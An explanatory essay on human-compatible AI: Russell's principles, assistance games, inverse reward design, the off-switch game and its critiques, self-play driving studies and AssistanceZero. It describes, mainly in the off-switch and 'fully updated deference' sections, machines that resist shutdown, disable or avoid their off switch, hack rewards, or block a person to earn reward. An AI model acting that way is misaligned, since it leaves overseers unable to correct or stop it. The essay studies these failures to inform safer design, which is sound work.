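# Human-compatible technology: what the design goal means and how it could be specified for economic systems

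## What does "human-compatible" mean as a goal for technology?

Human-compatible technology is technology that serves what people want when nobody can write down completely what that is. The phrase comes from research on artificial intelligence (AI), where Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses it for machines that work towards people's objectives while staying unsure what those objectives are. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction. A system is human-compatible in this sense if people can expect its actions to achieve their objectives and can correct it when it fails.

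Russell claims that engineers have mostly been building something else, even though this goal may seem too obvious to need a name. He also claims that several other disciplines, including economics, work on the same faulty plan. His argument rests on a handful of concepts, most of them older than computers.

### Objectives, preferences and proxies

An objective is whatever a person or system is trying to achieve. If a woman asks a travel agent to arrange her journey to her sister's wedding in another city, her objective is to arrive on time and in a fit state to enjoy it. Engineers often write a machine's objective as a number to make as large or as small as possible. A route planner, for instance, looks for the shortest driving time.

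A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another. The woman would rather arrive the evening before the wedding than that morning, and would rather arrive that morning than miss the ceremony. A utility function represents these rankings by giving higher numbers to the outcomes she prefers. For example, arriving the evening before might be worth 10 to her, arriving in the morning 8, and missing the ceremony 0.

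The numbers matter when outcomes are uncertain. A flight with a tight connection gets her there the evening before with probability 0.7 and otherwise makes her miss the wedding. A slow train gets her there in the morning for certain. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so the flight is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and the train is worth 8, and she should take the train. If missing the wedding were worth 5 to her, the flight would be worth 8.5 and she should fly. Her order of preference among the outcomes is the same in both cases, so a helper who knows only that order cannot tell which option is better for her.

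In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces this way of thinking to the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld, who proposed that people should maximise expected value. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility as the measure of value. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One such axiom is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

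The travel agent cannot measure whether his client will be fit to enjoy a wedding, so he sorts the options by price and hours of travel, which he can measure. Each is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody cares about. Proxies are often good enough, but the shortest journey may depart at four in the morning and make the client too tired to enjoy the wedding.

In this story the woman is the principal, the person for whom something is done, and the travel agent is the agent, the person who does it. Economists study such pairs because agents have interests of their own (an airline may be paying him a commission). AI researchers use "agent" more loosely, for anything that perceives and acts, even a thermostat, and Russell warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that this usage does not imply acting on anyone's behalf. He compares his own proposal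 to the economists' problem, except that a robot, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own, but lacks information about what the principal wants. This picture of one person and one machine leaves out the firm that builds and sells the robot, and that firm does have interests.

### The standard model and the case against it

Most AI systems follow what Russell calls the standard model, in which people fix an objective, put it into the machine, and let the machine find the best means of achieving it. A route-finding program receives a destination and a number for each road, such as its travel time, and searches for the route with the lowest total. A reinforcement learning system receives numerical rewards for what happens and searches by trial and error for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. The division between setting ends and finding means goes back to Aristotle,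 who wrote that we take the end as given and deliberate about means.

AI is one of several fields that optimise a given objective. Control theorists minimise cost functions, operations researchers maximise rewards, statisticians minimise expected losses, and economists, Russell adds, maximise the utility of individuals, the welfare of groups or the profit of corporations. In an earlier essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell argues that these fields teach a great deal about how to reach an objective but very little about how to find out which objective people really have. They treat the objective as given. If he is right, these other fields share AI's problem.

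The worry goes back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener considered machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once the machines have started. In a passage that Russell quotes, Wiener wrote that with such a machine we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The condition about interference matters because a slightly wrong purpose is tolerable if someone can stop the machine halfway.

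Russell starts from the claim that outside artificial settings such as a chessboard, people are very unlikely to state their objectives completely and correctly. A more capable machine does not solve this problem, because it is better at pursuing the objective as stated. It will also tend to protect its pursuit of that objective, a point Russell takes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Russell's example is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot needs no instinct of self-preservation to resist being switched off, since it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. Russell concludes that a highly competent machine with an incomplete objective is enough for catastrophe, even without malice or consciousness.

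In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell traces the error to a definition. He summarizes two thousand years of thought about intelligence by saying that humans are intelligent to the extent that we can expect our actions to achieve our objectives. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines, so that a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve *its* objectives. The definition is harmless for people, who are entitled to pursue their own ends, but machines have no such entitlement. People should want beneficial machines, whose actions we can expect to achieve *our* objectives. Those objectives are in us, and the machine has no direct access to them. The standard model still applies as a special case, for tasks narrow enough that someone can write down the whole objective.

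Some reviewers did not accept the catastrophic conclusion of this argument. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, objected in the *New York Times* in October 2019 that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment, so a truly intelligent machine would not carry out an absurd instruction to the letter. David Leslie, reviewing the book in *Nature*, similarly saw little intelligence in Russell's imagined robot that cures the oceans of acidity by suffocating mankind. The disagreement is partly about the word "intelligence", which Russell uses to mean only success at reaching an objective, whether or not the objective is sensible. Whether very capable machines would in practice pick up human judgment along with their other abilities is an empirical question that the definition cannot settle. But the case against the standard model does not depend on the answer.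 Russell's leading example is the software that selects social media posts to maximise clicks. He concedes that this software is not particularly intelligent, and it has no common sense that could be relied on to protect people.

### Three principles, and what they leave out

Russell proposes three principles to replace the standard model. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can. It starts out not knowing what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. *Human Compatible* addresses these principles to the people who design machines, rather than offering them as rules for a machine to look up. Quanta Magazine (2020) compared them to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which they resemble more in number and tone than in use. Researchers express the principles mathematically in assistance games, models in which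 a machine must maximise a person's utility function without being told what it is.

*Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* defined the machine's purpose as realising human "values", and Russell added that the machine has no purpose of its own and no innate desire to protect itself. The 2019 version replaced "values" with "preferences", which is harder to misread. Russell does not propose giving the machine ideal values of its own. It would learn from its owner, so a vegetarian's machine and a butcher's machine would learn different things. The word "values" wrongly suggests that engineers should choose a set of ideals, write them into the machine and let it hold people to them.

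Russell defines preferences as rankings of lotteries over complete futures. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, as in the choice between the flight and the train. A complete future is the whole course of events from now on. A person's preferences therefore include more than the small matters of taste that the word suggests in everyday speech. They cover everything she cares about in how the world goes, including what happens to other people and what happens after her death. If she wants her grandchildren to live in a free country, that is a preference, and a machine that helped her get cheap flights at the expense of their freedom would be failing her.

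"Behaviour" is equally broad. Russell counts choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, the objects people make and the institutions they live under as evidence of their preferences. The breadth is needed because no single choice reveals much about what a person wants from a complete future, but it also makes the evidence harder to interpret. In Russell's example, a chess player makes the moves that lose him the game, and a machine that assumed people always act on their preferences would conclude that he wanted to lose.

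The three principles leave several problems unsolved, all of which Russell lists as open research problems. They do not give a rule for a machine whose actions affect several people who want different things. They do not specify which preferences count when a person changes, and Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035. Nor do they by themselves forbid a machine to make its task easier by altering what people want. More fundamentally, the principles assume, without establishing, that preferences are the right thing for a machine to aim at.

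### How the term spread

Russell has long had doubts about the aims of his field. The textbook that he and Peter Norvig first published in 1995 ends with a section on what would happen if AI succeeded, which, as he recalls, reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 he thought this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. The phrase "human-compatible" became part of an institution's name in August 2016, when Berkeley opened the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) under his direction. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, gave $5,555,550 over five years to support the launch, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). Russell said at the time that the plan was to let robots observe people and learn from them. Having designers specify the values instead "would probably be a disaster", he said in a statement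 quoted in Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots That Can Learn Human Values*.

*Human Compatible* followed in October 2019 and made the term familiar outside AI research. A 2023 reissue added an afterword on developments since then. Russell's policy positions have changed more than his principles. He wrote in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that nobody was arguing for a curb on AI research, only for attention to its risks. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their largest models. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and strong public support. A design goal helps only if the people who build machines adopt it, and in 2022 Russell said he was less hopeful about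 enforcing standards than about reaching agreement on them.

### Older ideas of technology that fits people

Designers were trying to fit machines to people long before 2016. In human-centred design, which grew out of ergonomics and the study of how people use computers, designers watch users at work, build a prototype, test it on them and revise it. They usually check whether a person can do a task easily and without error. Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed from the 1990s on, also covers moral concerns such as privacy and fairness. It includes people who are affected by a system but never use it, such as patients when a hospital buys new records software.

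Ivan Illich, a priest and social critic, had a more political goal. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he called a tool convivial if people can use it easily, as often or as seldom as they like, for purposes they choose. The telephone was one of his examples, because anyone can call anyone and say what they like. He contrasted such tools with systems that become necessary once they grow past a certain size. For example, once cars have spread a city out, people who would rather walk no longer can. Illich wanted communities to limit the scale of their tools, a need that user testing would not have revealed.

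Russell relates his proposal to these ideas when he discusses the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, which calls on people to shape technology in accordance with human values and needs. He wants to go further because people cannot necessarily put those values and needs into words. In the older methods, designers find out what matters, build it in and release the product. Russell adds a machine that keeps learning from people what they want while it is in use. This helps where wants differ from person to person or emerge only in use, but it also makes the machine harder to inspect in advance than a product that stays fixed after release.

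Illich's test is stricter than Russell's about dependence, because a machine could satisfy every preference its owner shows and still leave her unable to manage without it. Russell recognises this danger. He imagines a humanity of lotus eaters who grow feeble as machines take over the running of their civilisation, and he suspects that people would short-sightedly build machines a little more helpful than is good for them. His three principles guard against this only to the extent that people prefer to stay capable and their behaviour shows it.

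### The other meaning: behaving as people expect

A second group of researchers uses "human-compatible" more narrowly, to describe an agent that fits in with the habits and conventions of the people around it. Such an agent may still not serve those people's goals. For example, a getaway driver who signals at every junction follows the same conventions as other drivers but helps only the robbers.

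The narrower problem arises from self-play, a training method in which a program learns by trial and error against copies of itself. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. In chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, and a strong player is strong against anybody. Driving is different because it depends on conventions, so a program that drives well among its copies can be dangerous to everyone else. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that nothing in self-play favors driving on the right side of the road over the left. Programs trained this way may also drive too close together for people to feel comfortable or have time to react, since each is dealing with a copy of itself.

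Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested whether a little human data would help. They took nine-second traffic scenes from recordings by the self-driving car company Waymo, 200 for training and 10,000 for testing, and ran them in a simulator. A simulated car earned a reward of 1 for getting within two metres of its destination and nothing otherwise. One set of programs trained on that reward alone. For another set, the researchers first fitted an imitator to 30 minutes of recorded driving, then trained each program to maximise its expected reward minus λ × D. D measures how far the program's probabilities of choosing each combination of steering and acceleration differ from the imitator's, and is zero when the two agree. The weight λ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. A value as small as 0.06 was enough to cut the average distance from the human driver's actual path by about 60 per cent.

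The main measure was the share of cars that collided. In one condition, the same program drove every car. In the other, it drove a single car while the rest repeated the human drivers' recorded movements. The table gives the percentages Cornelisse and Vinitsky report.

| Training | Collisions among copies, training scenes | Collisions among replayed humans, training scenes | Collisions among replayed humans, unseen scenes | Reached destination among replayed humans, unseen scenes |
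|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 3.97 | 24.20 | 27.30 | 67.40 |
| Self-play with human data | 2.98 | 10.10 | 14.65 | 76.30 |
| Imitation alone | 13.97 | 12.00 | 14.40 | 43.95 |

The two kinds of self-play perform almost equally well among copies. Among human trajectories, the collision rate of plain self-play rises about sixfold, while the rate of self-play with human data roughly triples and stays far lower. A test among copies would have missed most of this difference. On unseen scenes, the imitator collides about as rarely as the program that combines both methods but reaches its destination much less often, so copying people is not enough either. All the figures in the last three columns need caution because the replayed drivers do not react. They drive straight into a car that pulls out, where a human would brake. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that only driving on real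 roads can truly measure compatibility with human drivers.

A larger study two years later, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, got much lower collision rates. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) define a human-compatible agent as one that blends in with human drivers, and they trained theirs on 20 billion simulated steps. They tested it in 10,000 scenes not used in training, again with replayed human traffic, and counted only collisions the program caused. A program trained by self-play alone caused collisions in 2.1 per cent of scenes. Adding 30 minutes of human data reduced this to 0.7 per cent, and three hours reduced it to 0.6 per cent. The crashes were also milder, with the share above 15 miles per hour falling from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. However, with 30 minutes of human data, cars left the road somewhat more often, in 1.4 per cent of scenes compared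 with 0.6 per cent for self-play alone. On the 200 hardest scenes, the programs trained with human data still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent. The whole study took place in simulation.

The human data also slowed the cars down. Programs trained by self-play alone finished a scene in 38 steps on average, while those that also used human data took 64. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which counts for less the later it comes, so a program trained by self-play alone hurries. People mostly want to arrive on time, not as early as possible. This habit is called satisficing, which means stopping once a threshold is met instead of continuing to optimise.

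This work uses "human-compatible" differently from Russell but starts from the same difficulty, which is that it is hard to specify what people want. A reward for reaching the destination poorly describes what people want from a car, so the researchers relied on human behaviour to supply what the reward left out. Cornelisse and Vinitsky say it is unclear whether a penalty for unusual driving can make up for the missing parts. Their cars also have no uncertainty about the objective built in, and they never ask a passenger anything. They learned how people drive from half an hour of recordings and did not continue learning after training.

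## How can a machine serve goals it has not been told?

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defines the assistance game to turn Russell's three principles into something a program can compute. The game has two players, a human and a machine. Both receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what determines it.

The model corrects an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person and infers which reward would explain her behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in building a helper this way. First, a machine that adopted the reward it inferred would watch people make their morning coffee and learn to try to get coffee for itself, instead of helping them get theirs. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as if she were alone. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently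 as possible is a poor teacher, because she never stops to show where she keeps the spare coffee or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

### The assistance game

Formally, an assistance game consists of:

- S, the set of possible states of the world.
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the machine (R for robot).
- T, a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
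- Θ, the set of possible values of a parameter θ (theta) that encodes what the person wants. Only she observes θ.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward that both players receive.
- P₀, the probability of each combination of starting state and θ. Both players know it, and it gives the machine its prior, meaning its probabilities before it has observed anything.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

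In every round, both players see the state and each chooses an action. They then receive the reward and see what the other did, and the world moves to its next state. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

In one of the paper's examples, a person and a machine make paperclips and staples. The person can make two items, while the machine can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the machine initially treats every value of θ as equally likely.

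She acts first and makes two paperclips. The machine then updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, weighting each value of θ by how likely it makes her choice. A person who thinks only of her own two items makes paperclips when θ is above 0.5 and staples when it is below. So the machine rules out everything below 0.5, and the average of the remaining values is 0.75. It then makes ninety paperclips, because they are worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 on average, compared with 50 for fifty of each and 22.5 for ninety staples.

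This serves her badly if she likes the two almost equally. With θ = 0.52, her own two paperclips are worth 1.04 and the machine's ninety are worth 46.8, whereas fifty of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one of each herself. Her own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the machine infers that she is close to indifferent and makes fifty of each, so the total rises from 47.84 to 51. She has a motive to teach the machine, though none was written into the game, because its mistakes reduce her own payoff.

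Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the current state and the machine's probabilities over θ are enough for the best possible play, so the machine needs no record of everything that has happened. This reduces the game to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see everything, which is much easier than the general problem of coordinating players with hidden information. The planning problem is still hard, and for years researchers solved only very small assistance games.

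### A written objective as evidence

People also tell machines what they want by writing objectives for them. Under the standard model, the machine treats the objective as final. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the machine instead treat the objective as one more piece of evidence about what the designer wanted.

The method starts from an assumption about designers. A designer has some environment in mind, M, in which she tries out her objective. She is more likely to write a given objective the better the behaviour it produces there, judged by what she truly wants. If w* stands for the true objective and w for the written one, then

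P(w | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × expected true value, in M, of the behaviour that w produces).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how careful the designer is. At β = 0 she writes objectives at random, and at high values she nearly always writes one that works well in M. Bayes' rule then runs the inference backwards, from the objective she wrote to the objectives she might have meant:

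P(w* | w, M) ∝ P(w | w*, M) × P(w*).

Suppose a designer gives a robot lawnmower points for cutting long grass and takes points away for driving over gravel. Her test garden had no flower beds, so she wrote nothing about flowers. In a garden full of tulips, a standard mower treats them as worth zero and drives through them whenever that is shorter. A mower using inverse reward design takes into account that she wrote the objective for the test garden. Her objective would have produced the same behaviour there whether she loves flowers, hates them or does not care. Its omission of flowers is therefore no evidence about them, and the mower stays as uncertain about flowers as it was at the start, although it has learned a good deal about grass and gravel.

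An uncertain mower could still cut down the tulips if it averaged over all the possibilities, because the good ones could cancel out the bad ones. It also needs a rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, or a chance to ask. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method in which the machine avoids risk in situations it has not met before and can ask the user about those where it is highly uncertain. The survey reports that, in the original experiments, the method reduced reward hacking, in which a machine scores well on the written objective by doing something its designer did not want.

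To make this inference, the machine must know which objectives the designer was choosing from and how it would have behaved under each, according to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). The written objective is a weighted sum of features that someone has specified or that the machine has learned beforehand. If the mower cannot represent flowers as one of these features, it cannot be uncertain about how much they matter.

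### The off switch

A machine that is unsure of its objective has a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows why in a game with a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for her to permit it or press the off switch.

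If she is perfectly informed and rational, she permits the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is the larger of the two numbers, max(U, 0). Its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. For every possible U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, and averages keep that order:

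E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0.

So waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +50 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4, and a human who knows which it is can stop the robot. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10, while waiting for the human to decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30. The difference of 20 is the expected loss that the human prevents, and therefore the value of her information to the robot.

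The result depends on a link between what the human does and what is good for her. Suppose something random, such as lightning, shuts the robot down half the time. Waiting then yields half of 10 on average, so the robot should act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot is in the same position if it models the human as a random part of its surroundings. It has a reason to keep its off switch only if it treats a press of the switch as information about U.

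Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting now yields 0.6 × (1 − e) × 50 from good actions she permits, minus 0.4 × e × 50 from bad ones she permits, which comes to 30 − 50e. This beats the 10 from acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 90 per cent sure that the action is good, acting yields 40 and waiting yields 45 − 50e, so waiting is better only if e is below 0.1. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as here, a robot that thinks the action is probably good should wait only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be.

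| Probability that the action is good | Acting yields | Waiting for a perfect human yields | Wait only if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 45 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 49 | 49.5 | 0.01 |

A constant error rate is a simplification. In the original paper, the human permits the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β now means a less rational person. She errs mostly when little is at stake. With β at 50, she would permit an action worth −50 about 27 per cent of the time, but one worth −500 only about once in 22,000. This assumption is generous, since high-stakes decisions are often hard to judge. The paper's example of a bad judge is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch within reach.

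For this kind of human, and a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the advantage of waiting over the better alternative:

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope is the rate at which her chance of permitting the action rises with its value. Waiting is therefore more attractive when she responds sharply to U and when the robot has more doubt. The chance that she overrules the robot's best guess, multiplied by how good that guess looks, counts against waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

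A robot kept permanently unsure of what people want would defer to everyone and be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy signal of a customer's preferences, and found that it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less valuable, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

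### When the machine grows confident

The last column of the table is the basis of a long-running objection. A robot that learns about people will usually become more confident, and as it does, the rate of human error it can tolerate shrinks towards zero. Suppose people ask a machine to let them shut it down because they know something about its goal that it does not. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an online Arbital entry by critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the machine may prefer to learn this by observing them and then carry on. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede part of this in the off-switch paper. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U, and they warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and decide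 afterwards.

The natural reply is that the robot defers less only as deference becomes less useful. If the robot is 99 per cent sure and that figure is accurate, it will be wrong to act once in a hundred times. A human who errs more often than that would make things worse by her own standards if she overruled it.

That reply holds if the probabilities are accurate, but Ryan Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that errors in the machine's model can remove its incentive to obey, however uncertain it remains. In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, with both values of θ equally likely. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error that makes the machine calculate +54 where the true value is −50. A machine with this error takes the risky action whatever the person orders and whatever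 it has learned about θ. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the expected payoff by 2.5, more than the rest of the game can add.

An off switch helps if the machine is wired to shut down when told to, regardless of its calculations. Without that wiring the switch does not help, because the faulty machine calculates that obeying would forfeit a large gain. With it, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. Even this fails if the faulty machine can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey tried two repairs. Rewarding the machine for shutting down makes a sound machine shut down as well, so nothing gets done. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works only if avoiding the switch reduces its reward. If avoidance brings even a small gain, the machine avoids the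 switch.

The two objections are strongest together. Suppose a robot calculates that an action is good with probability 0.99 when the correct figure is 0.6, and that the human errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting yields 49 and waiting yields 47, so it acts. With the correct probability, acting yields 10 and waiting yields 27.5. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a more vivid example of a machine that is about to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and whose only uncertainty about human preferences is which colour that is.

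Defenders can answer that designers should give the machine a wide prior that excludes nothing people might care about, so that a protest always counts as evidence. Carey considers this and doubts that anyone can do it, because reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable and any shortcut could introduce an unnoticed error. The dispute is partly about what an off switch is for. The theorem supports it as one more way for a well-built machine to learn what people want. The critics want it in case the machine is badly built, and they seem to be right that a safeguard is no use then if it depends on the rest of the design being correct. Carey suggests relying on weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified module works.

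### AssistanceZero

For most of their history, assistance games were too small to show much about how they would work in practice, with around ten possible goals in a small grid. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a building task modelled on the video game Minecraft. A person wants to build a particular house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and the assistant cannot see her plan. They both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each wrong one. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, but real houses have enough structure for an assistant to guess what comes next. It can dig out the foundation once she has marked the outline, but it has to watch her for longer before it can help with decoration.

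Proximal policy optimisation, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, failed at this. Early in training, an assistant that knows nothing about the house places most of its blocks wrongly, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to build nothing. The best version built 7.2 per cent of the house, and only after Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant solely for the blocks it placed itself. They point out that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since such an assistant may gain by stopping the person from acting so that it can place the blocks instead.

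AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search relies on knowing the rules and the score, but an assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are correct. So AssistanceZero's network also predicts the person's actions and the type of block that belongs at each location. The search uses these predictions to estimate where each possible action would lead.

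Training takes far more games than anyone would play, so the researchers also needed a simulated person. Simulated players that maximised the reward built much faster than people do and predicted human actions badly. Programs that imitated recorded players predicted well, but their small errors accumulated. After 20 minutes, the best of them had finished 71 per cent of a house, compared with 95 per cent for real people. A combination of imitation and planning reached 91 per cent. All the programs that used imitation learned from the same 18 recorded sessions with five people.

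Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant with two others, which they trained in ways similar to commercial systems. One predicted the next human action, much as code completion does. The other received further training on sessions in which an expert player acted as the assistant. This corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate answers written by people. Each assistant worked with the simulated person on houses it had not seen in training.

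| Assistant | House completed (%) | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

Sixteen people also tried the assistants. Each built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person removed one or two of the extra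 blocks, it removed the rest.

This is good evidence that assistance games can be solved at a useful size, but weaker evidence that they work better than the way companies train language models. The comparison did not include an assistant trained on human ratings, because Laidlaw and colleagues found no sensible way to rate single moves such as a step to the left, and the imitation-trained assistant had only about nine sessions of expert help to learn from. The task also removes much of the original difficulty, because the person has a complete plan in front of her, the plan never changes, and the researchers told the assistant what form the goal takes and how it is scored.

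Finishing the house is also a narrow measure of help, because someone who wants to become a better builder may be worse off with an assistant that does a quarter of the work. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* that constant assistance can produce over-reliance. They trained a drone-racing coach to improve how well the learner would fly without it, rather than to share the learner's reward for flying well now. In a study with 33 people, those it coached cut their lap times by 27.9 per cent on average, compared with 11.3 and 6.2 per cent under two other methods.

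### Guarantees and shortcuts from 2026

AssistanceZero works in tests but has no proof that it will play well. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives proofs for a simpler game. In each of T rounds, the person acts on a preference, which may change between rounds. The assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward. They have no common language at first, so her actions must both get things done and serve as signals.

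The measure of success is regret, the gap between what the pair earn and a fraction of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight. The fraction is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, where e now means the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players under which total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of her actions into strategies for the assistant, total regret grows only as the square root of T, and halving regret per round takes about four times as many rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction above 1 − 1/e unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

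The assumptions limit how far this applies to a household robot. The person has to follow an algorithm of her own, which few people will do. The assistant learns the exact reward after each round, whereas a real one seldom gets a number for how satisfied its user is. The sequence of preferences is also fixed before play starts, so nothing the assistant does can change what the person wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning is fundamentally limited once preferences can respond to earlier rounds.

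Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look for games in which the machine can identify the goal from a single action. Their example again uses blocks. Two are already in place, and the person and the robot will each add one. The person wants one of two shapes. The first, called "wide" here, needs both new blocks at the side, and the "mixed" shape needs one at the side and one on top.

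She wants the wide shape and puts her block at the side. A robot that interprets her move as if she were working alone learns little, because someone who wanted the mixed shape might have started the same way. If the robot initially gave the wide shape probability b, it can raise this to at most 2b/(1 + b). Starting from 0.25, it reaches at most 0.4, which is below one half, so it puts its own block on top and builds the wrong shape. Placing her block on top would not have helped either, so she has no move that gets her the shape she wants, however rational the robot assumes she is.

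A robot that expects her to signal her goal does better. It infers that if she wanted the mixed shape, she would have placed her block on top, because that rules out the wide shape and lets even a naive robot work out what to do next. A block at the side therefore means she wants the wide shape, and the robot completes it whatever its starting probabilities. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible play when every goal has its own distinguishing action and the person loses nothing by signalling. It takes about as much computation as planning for a goal the robot already knows.

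The proof also takes the limit of a perfectly rational person, and the evidence consists of calculations on the block example, without human participants. Real people may not be signalling at all. If someone who wants the mixed shape happens to start at the side, this robot would become certain of the wrong goal. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) had already proved, more generally, that a robot that takes a teaching person literally always does better than a robot that expects teaching from a person who is not teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that a robot attuned to signals gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is imperfect. That seems right for users who discover how the robot interprets their actions, but only a study with real users could show how many do.

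### Language models: ratings and written principles

The most widely used assistants, language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, were developed separately from assistance games. Their developers first train a network to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same request. The developers fit a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r such that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability close to 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model before this adjustment.

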